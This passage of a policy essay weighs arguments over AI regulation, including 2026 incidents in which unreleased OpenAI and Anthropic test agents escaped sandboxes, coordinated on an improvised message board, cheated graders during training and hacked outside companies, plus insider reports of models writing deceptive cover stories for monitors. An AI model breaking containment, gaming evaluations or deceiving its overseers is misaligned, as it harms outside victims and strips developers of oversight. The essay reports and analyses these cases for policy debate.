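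Zvi Mowshowitz collected these reactions and a more charitable explanation on thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will. The company had some reason to be, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock agreed that someone who took safety seriously might still limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. That concern would explain why the draft gives a judge the final decision, but it hardly explains why the draft lets evaluators certify themselves.

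Alex Bores, the New York politician who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, compared the draft with Anthropic's own June framework. In that framework, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override state law without enacting federal rules at least as strong as the ones Anthropic proposed. Bores found the draft weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected the framework. The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. By 30 November Amodei was asking for a federal law that would let states be stricter in most areas.

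The draft is good evidence that a company, even one that calls itself safety-first, protects its own interests when it writes the rules, but it is poor evidence for the particular scheme that Sacks and LeCun describe. Under the draft, a company could release a model without prior approval unless a judge stopped it. A firm that had invented a danger in order to get strict rules is unlikely to have drafted such lenient ones. People who worry about regulatory capture should look for weak rules as well as strict ones.

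### Warnings from people with less to gain

Some of those who warn about extinction have no AI company to promote. Russell, a university professor, wants AI developers to need a licence, as companies in aviation and medicine do. He told AFP that the existential fears do not concern current systems, which makes the fears less useful for advertising those systems. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". In October the newsletter Transformer, which published Hashim's article, ran a headline with Bengio's advice that people who put safety first should leave the frontier companies.

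Wilcox questions whether Coxon's warning was spontaneous, because a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. But someone who resigns to warn the public presumably wants to be heard, so his use of the firm is weak evidence about his sincerity.

Academics also have interests, including reputations and research grants. LeCun replies to them that their fears help the lobbyists. This in effect treats them as Yandle's Baptists, whose sincerity makes them useful to the bootleggers. He may be right about the politics, but in making this argument he concedes that at least some of the warnings are more than marketing.

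### What a motive can settle

A warning can be true even if the person giving it benefits from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but houses do burn down. Similarly, whether an unreleased model can break into a hospital's network depends on the model and the network, not on whether its developer profits from the warning.

Motive matters when listeners cannot check a claim for themselves. Il Foglio distinguishes the breach of Hugging Face from Amodei's forecast of a swarm that takes over the internet. There are three separate accounts of the breach, from OpenAI itself, METR and Hugging Face, the victim. Amodei did not explain how he arrived at his forecast. It is reasonable to accept the accounts of the breach and to discount the forecast somewhat, since it rests on the judgement of a man who runs an AI company. LeCun's assurance that human-level AI will arrive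 slowly deserves a similar discount.

It matters even more who drafts the law. The drafter decides who will pay the evaluators, who can overrule the company and which state laws the bill will override. A company that writes the bill can make each of these choices in its own favour, often in a clause that few people read. Legislators need the companies' technical knowledge, but they can take the warnings seriously and still have somebody else write the bill.

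### The complaint about distraction

The Wire Science connects the charges of self-interest and distraction, suggesting that AI companies like to talk about a hypothetical threat because this requires much less sacrifice than dealing with the harm they already do.

The best-known version of the complaint came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The 2023 pause letter had cited *Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Three days after the letter appeared, they replied in a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

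The researchers said the letter ignored harms that were already happening. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build products, synthetic media were reproducing oppression and polluting public information, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. They blamed the letter's priorities on what they called the dangerous ideology of longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority.

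They also objected to calling AI systems "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language holds the program responsible instead of the company that built it. This point is sound, and people who fear extinction can accept it. If OpenAI's agents break into a network, OpenAI should answer for it, whether or not the agents have minds.

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, as saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

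The four researchers wanted laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models, which would substantially affect laboratory work. They would probably find LeCun's distinction between products and research too generous to the companies. Someone could support both their disclosure rules and Amodei's risk assessments.

The journal Nature made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial as an example of critics wanting to set aside the question of extinction. The word "today" implies that attention is scarce and that one worry displaces another, an assumption researchers can test.

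### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction charge on 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Participants were assigned to read five news headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not influence the answers.

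Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how great their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. Every group in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

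One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance (P = 0.051). The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points. Its figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the rise is indistinguishable from zero, and a drop as large as 0.42 would not fit the data.

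The paper's title is therefore a little bolder than its results, which show no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. She does not seem to have wanted to defend the people who fear extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her post announcing the result, in which she called their concern "sci-fi doom".

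The experiments measured what people said after reading a few headlines once. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and so might news of a real breach, which nobody had read in 2024. More importantly, the participants were members of the public recruited through a survey website, not legislators or the people who fund research. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

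Legislators may well react differently from the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy organisations and a think tank, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, whereas hearing about jobs or mental health makes people more concerned. But Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's resignation jolted some members of Congress while three senators were preparing a safety bill. Because Congress has limited time, the hours it spends on extinction can't also go to discrimination.

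There are some signs that governments can deal with both existential risk and present harms. President Biden's executive order of 2023 covered weapons, synthetic media and algorithmic discrimination. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had called for the pause, said in autumn 2023 that the dispute was starting to "melt away". Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported that he thought people worried about extinction had realised they needed those worried about immediate harms as allies.

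A law about catastrophic risk could still hurt people whom AI already harms if it overrode the state laws that protect them. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws on frontier AI, but Hashim notes that both explicitly exempt child safety laws and some others. A state law on discrimination by hiring software would remain in force only if the exemption covered it.

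## Whether unreleased systems have already caused harm

People who want to regulate AI products but not research generally assume that a model does little harm until outsiders can use it. Several incidents in 2026 make it possible to check this, especially those in which the model was not on sale and the victim was outside the company. How an incident became known also matters, because people cannot sue, complain or legislate over something they have not heard about.

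### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its customers get, in closed environments that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 9 July an agent broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal, and that over the next few days agents got into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

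A research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, and never intended to release, carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, played a smaller part. Its agents copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. Even the strictest pre-release safety check would not have caught Internal Model 1, because OpenAI would never have submitted it.

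Internal Model 1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size alone does not explain what it did. OpenAI thinks training may have contributed. During one of the model's training runs, agents cheated in increasingly elaborate ways, and the training rewarded them for it.

The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which were probably impossible, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the grading program would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

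OpenAI let outside researchers Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both research organisations, spend six days at the company investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but from 8 July roughly 1,200 of them found and used a message board that one agent had improvised. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 agents joined the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched.

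Accounts differ slightly on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching its datasets for answers, and OpenAI also treats looking up solutions as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly trying to find out how the grading program worked. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

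This evidence does not fit well with Yann LeCun's claim that the agents had done exactly what their operators asked. The operators had asked for attacks on particular test targets. Agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined the attack anyway. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reports that another agent refused to take part after reasoning that the activity was malicious.

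### How independent the review was

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, and it let them print only thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

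One LessWrong commenter called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. METR itself has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

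The review's scope seems a more serious limit than the redactions. It left out earlier incidents during training, the later breach of OpenAI's own network, and how OpenAI handled the whole affair. The review gives good independent evidence of the attack itself. A regulator would particularly want to check what OpenAI knew beforehand, but the public has only the company's word for that.

### How long the breach stayed hidden

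According to OpenAI's own timeline, an agent first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. In early July the agents overloaded a software service and caused an outage. The managers who dealt with the outage did not know about the agents' message board. They rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

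Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the alarm to the break-in on 20 July and told the public the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

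OpenAI disclosed the incident within about a day of understanding what had happened, but eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access. A law requiring companies to report serious breaches promptly after discovering them would hardly have brought the disclosure forward. To bring it forward significantly, the law would have needed to cover the smaller escapes that staff noticed in May, when no outside company was known to have been harmed.

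### Anthropic's three breaches and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own tests. Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free* reports that Anthropic searched for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that "should have been sealed off", and found three cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that systems under test had hacked into three outside companies undetected, which Anthropic made public on 30 July.

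Anthropic's Claude models breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests between April and July, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reported that the models took login details, planted malicious software in genuine code repositories and searched the internet for poorly protected machines. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) named the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally.

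The models' status was therefore mixed, as it was at OpenAI. But Anthropic's testing exposed the three companies, and none of them had to be a customer to be harmed. A rule about the sale of Claude would not have changed how Anthropic set up its tests.

These details come from Anthropic's search of its own records, so outsiders have to rely on the company to have reported everything. The earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic might have taken much longer to find it if OpenAI had not made a public disclosure first.

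Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during its cyber tests. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two of the actions. The institute disclosed them in an incident report, which the AI Incident Database files under an incident dated 26 July.

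In this case a government was running the models, and neither was a secret research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, so it adds little to the argument about unreleased work inside companies. But it does show a drawback of more testing before release, because a test of hacking ability can itself put outsiders at risk, even when a public body runs it.

There may be more cases. Meta has reported that its models also escaped test environments, and by early August OpenAI was investigating further escapes by its own models.

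### Whether these were only badly run tests

Like LeCun, many security specialists blame careless testing. Experts told Axios in August that the companies could have prevented the weaknesses in their test environments. The companies had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards to see what the models could do, and the models broke into real systems while trying to complete the tests. Researchers interviewed for Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) thought that companies that remove these safeguards could do more to make the test environments secure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) instead criticises OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

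On this reading, ordinary security law can deal with the problem. A victim can sue a negligent developer, the police can investigate unauthorised access to a computer, and neither needs a theory of superintelligence. Jensen Huang of Nvidia similarly argued that developers would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability if their models caused damage. He thought laboratories should shut down if their models proved unsafe, but Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that he called the fears a distraction.

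The sceptics are right that better containment would probably have prevented these breaches, and that nobody has demonstrated any malice towards the victims. OpenAI is now building more isolated test environments. But the sceptics' explanation does not support the view that law should begin with products. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that its production guardrails would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Those guardrails covered its customers' agents but not the agents in its own laboratory, so in this respect the model was more dangerous because it was unreleased.

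In May, the agents were already leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet during training, weeks before the tests that led to the breach, so relaxed safeguards in a cyber test do not explain that behavior. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A sealed environment would have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face, but they would still have tended to look for a way out.

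Before suing, a victim also has to find out whose agents did the damage. Hugging Face did not know for several days. The three companies that Anthropic's models breached may not have known about the breaches for months. Criminal law is also hard to apply, because hacking laws mostly cover people who break in deliberately, and no one at either company seems to have wanted these break-ins.

The breaches refute the claim that AI harms outsiders only after release, but they give little help in estimating the probability of extinction. The harm consisted of stolen credentials, exposed data and a lot of work for security staff. OpenAI's agents got in each other's way and gained nothing from the attack. One of the three investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this was a major warning shot and might be the last, but stressed that this was a personal view. The worry is reasonable,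 but inferring a permanent loss of human control from this breach requires further claims about how capable future agents will be and whether people could still stop them, which an incident that people did stop cannot establish.

### What insiders told Axios

Rumours had circulated about more powerful models inside the laboratories before Mills (2026) published a detailed news story on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They also said that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

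According to Mills, researchers have seen the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If this is common, it could undermine the chain-of-thought monitors that OpenAI is now spending more on.

Mills names none of these sources and does not say how often the models hid their reasoning, in what tests, or how many employees share the fears. "Impossible to contain" could mean that a model defeated the best available precautions or that it escaped from a badly built test environment, as earlier models had. The account is plausible given what both companies have admitted about the summer, and it justifies further questions, but it is much weaker evidence than METR's review, which is signed and describes its methods. Later stories in Business Standard and Tom's Hardware rely on the Axios report, so they do not confirm it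 independently.

Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another suggestion is to keep the most capable models inside the companies permanently and sell outsiders only products that use them. A law that applies only at release would then never cover the world's most powerful AI.

An Anthropic spokesperson responded to part of this suggestion, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and cited delays in a recent model's training that had allowed more time for security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic wants to appear responsible, but its statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators can ignore a model until it goes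 on sale.

In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had no plans to offer the model to anyone else. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Mythos earlier in the year.

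### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A model like this could be dangerous without breaking into anything, by helping its developer build more capable successors faster than anyone can check them. Dario Amodei's waiting period is supposed to slow that loop. There would be no victim to report it, so the evidence consists mainly of companies' statistics about their own work.

In September, Anthropic published the best-known figure, an estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, including that 26 per cent, Claude does at least large pieces under close direction. Anthropic found no area where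 Claude worked fully autonomously.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic produced the index by examining internal records such as Slack messages and rating the work on a six-level scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that companies have no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is probably too large to be an artefact of the method, but the exact figures are less reliable.

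The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before. The whole would then take 74 per cent of the original time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's help instead made 90 per cent of the work twice as fast and left the rest unchanged, the total time would fall to 55 per cent, and research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Partial help with nearly all the work could therefore speed up research more than fully automating 26 per cent of it.

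In November, METR estimated that AI help had made Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, which is close to the second result. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the doubling in this example is an assumption. Real research also has to wait for chips and long experiments, however fast the coding is. But the calculation shows that a large acceleration would not require AI to do research on its own.

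Measures of output can easily exaggerate progress. Business Standard reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Nobody claims its models were improving eight times as fast. Much of the extra code may serve experiments that lead nowhere, or may be longer than what a person would have written.

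After Mythos appeared, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Epoch AI, which combines 37 benchmarks into an index of capability, found faster progress but dated the change to early 2024. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led almost none of the company's research until 2026, so something else must explain most of that earlier acceleration. Todd's judgement and METR's later estimate are compatible if AI's contribution grew during the year, as Anthropic's figures suggest. In September, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

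Whether faster research is dangerous depends partly on whether safety work speeds up as well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions that benchmarks cannot answer, and proposes that companies track it. Anthropic reports that in one week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety, compared with about 12 per cent for research that AI itself was driving. The safety share was therefore higher where AI drove the research, though most of the computing power still went to other work. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs more thought than computation.

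Supervision is also becoming automatic. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw about 50. This may be adequate if the automatic monitors are good. But if models are learning to write cover stories, as the sources told Mills, the 50 transcripts people see may not be the important ones.

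Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies, which outsiders rarely get. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says in *When AI Builds AI* that the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the developers. It warns that an extreme acceleration may therefore be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. A company whose research suddenly accelerated would have strong commercial reasons not to disclose it, even though that is when outsiders would most need to know.

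## How likely a catastrophe must be to justify a rule

Nobody can use the break-ins of 2026 to calculate the chance of extinction, but governments often act on risks they cannot measure precisely. The probability needed to justify a rule depends on how burdensome the rule would be and how much of the danger it would remove.

### The expected-value test

Economists often judge a precaution by comparing its cost with the loss it prevents on average. By this test, a rule pays if

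p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance of catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that chance that the rule removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the loss the rule itself causes. L and C must be in the same unit, such as lives or dollars.

As an illustration, suppose that the probability of a catastrophe, p, is 1 per cent, that a rule removes a tenth of the danger, and that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The rule would then save an expected 0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion, or 8 million, lives. Suppose also that the rule's only drawback is a six-month delay to advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year, so about 30 million die in six months. If earlier AI would have prevented about 27 per cent of those deaths, the delay would lead to about 8 million deaths, as many as the rule is expected to prevent.

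Hospitals would probably prevent few deaths with a new model in its first six months. But a delay also postpones every later improvement by six months, so the calculation should use the share of deaths that AI would prevent once people had learned to use it well. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p, with r still at 10 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Expected lives the rule saves | Share of deaths AI must prevent for the delay to cost as much |
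|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 0.27% |
| 1% | 8 million | 27% |
| 3.75% | 30 million | 100% |
| 10% | 80 million | 267% (impossible) |

If the probability of catastrophe, p, were 0.01 per cent, delaying one decent medical advance would do more harm than the rule prevented. If p were above 3.75 per cent, the delay would be justified even if AI could prevent every death. The share of the danger that the rule removes, r, matters just as much as p. If the rule removed only 1 per cent of the danger instead of 10 per cent, p would have to be ten times as high to give the same result. The public argument is mostly about p, although r is about as hard to estimate and depends on how well the rule is drafted.

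The illustration leaves out a lot, including AI's economic benefits and the people who would never be born after an extinction. It also treats all deaths alike, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead examines how high a chance of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth.

### What the surveys found

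The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

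One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. In the 2023 survey, the same question had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers varied widely. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

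Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median view was something like a 10 per cent chance that "this technology kills us all if we keep building it". That overstates the result, because the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

Because so few people replied, those who were worried may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this concern, mostly with data from 2023, when 15 per cent replied. The invitation did not mention risk, AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. This is good evidence that a few very worried respondents did not produce the 2023 result.

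The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date moved to 2098, and it is hard to see why that should take 56 years longer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction, but the answers to that question varied less. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the survey asked.

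By contrast, only 3 per cent of researchers mentioned existential risk when an open question asked what worried them most about AI, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. These answers are compatible with the earlier result, since somebody can think that extinction has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

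The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. Interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research over-represent them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

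### What the forecasters found

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which describes a survey from May and June 2026, covers a catastrophe smaller than extinction, in which AI directly causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

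The calculation does not depend on extinction. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of 8 billion people and had a 10 per cent chance of happening, then with r at a tenth, the expected number of lives saved would again be 8 million. An earlier tournament run by the institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

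The institute asked what would happen in two different worlds, not what a law would achieve. A world in which AI turns out to be hard to improve may be safer for reasons that no law could reproduce, so the gap between 10 and 2 per cent is not a reliable basis for setting r, the benefit of slowing down, at 80 per cent.

Another panel's estimates were much more alarming. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. IDM notes that such a chance would be intolerable under many risk frameworks and would require action. However, financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe. A bad cyberattack could cause such losses without killing anybody, so we can infer very little about extinction from this result.

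Any of these numbers needs adjusting before it can serve as p. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, which for the latest AI Impacts survey is nearly twice the median. Also, p is the chance of catastrophe *without* the rule, whereas most forecasters presumably factor in the laws they expect. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought smaller disasters would trigger protective mandates before a tenth of humanity died. If their estimates are low because they expect regulation, those estimates are not evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

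Even people who agreed about how likely a catastrophe is could disagree about what to do. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked respondents what global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster progress, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace. But 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, his former colleague Evan Hubinger estimated the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific", The Standard reported. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim unsupported by data. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute,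 a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that scientific claims must be falsifiable, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

Critics are right to doubt the numerical forecasts of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of houses, but humanity has not gone extinct before. The forecasts also differ too much to be measurements of the same thing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 per cent with Yann LeCun's of effectively zero, and reports that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a split between experts who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. An expert's percentage may mostly reflect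 which of these views they hold.

But that does not mean the danger is small. AI Impacts concedes that its forecasts are probably not "highly reliable", but argues that every policy, including doing nothing, relies on some guess about the future. Abbass himself wants governments to regulate AI in an agile way. Legislators can also act on a judgement that gives no probability. For example, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" that people could irreversibly lose control very soon.

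Calculating how likely a catastrophe must be to justify the rule avoids relying on anybody's estimate of that likelihood. If AI would eventually prevent 10 per cent of deaths, the same six-month delay would result in 3 million deaths that AI could have prevented, and the rule would be justified if p is above 0.375 per cent. An opponent who accepts the other assumptions must be fairly confident that p is lower than that. Someone who thinks nobody can know p cannot be that confident, but could still reject the rule on the grounds that it would not work.

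The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey that also compared risk with tolerance. Most of the national security specialists surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe equalled or exceeded what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the work, and "tolerance" is a vague term, but the survey's question is closer to the one legislators face.

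### Acting without a reliable probability

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This version is modest because it rules out only one reason for delay and still requires measures to be cost-effective.

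Irreversible harm deserves extra weight because people cannot learn from it. A government that regulates too strictly loses some benefits for a while, notices and can relax the rule, but nobody corrects the mistake if it regulates too little and everyone dies. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a version of this argument in 1974 about developing wild land. Building a dam destroys a valley for good, while leaving the valley alone keeps both choices open. If people expect to learn more about the valley's value, waiting can be worthwhile even when building looks slightly better on today's evidence.

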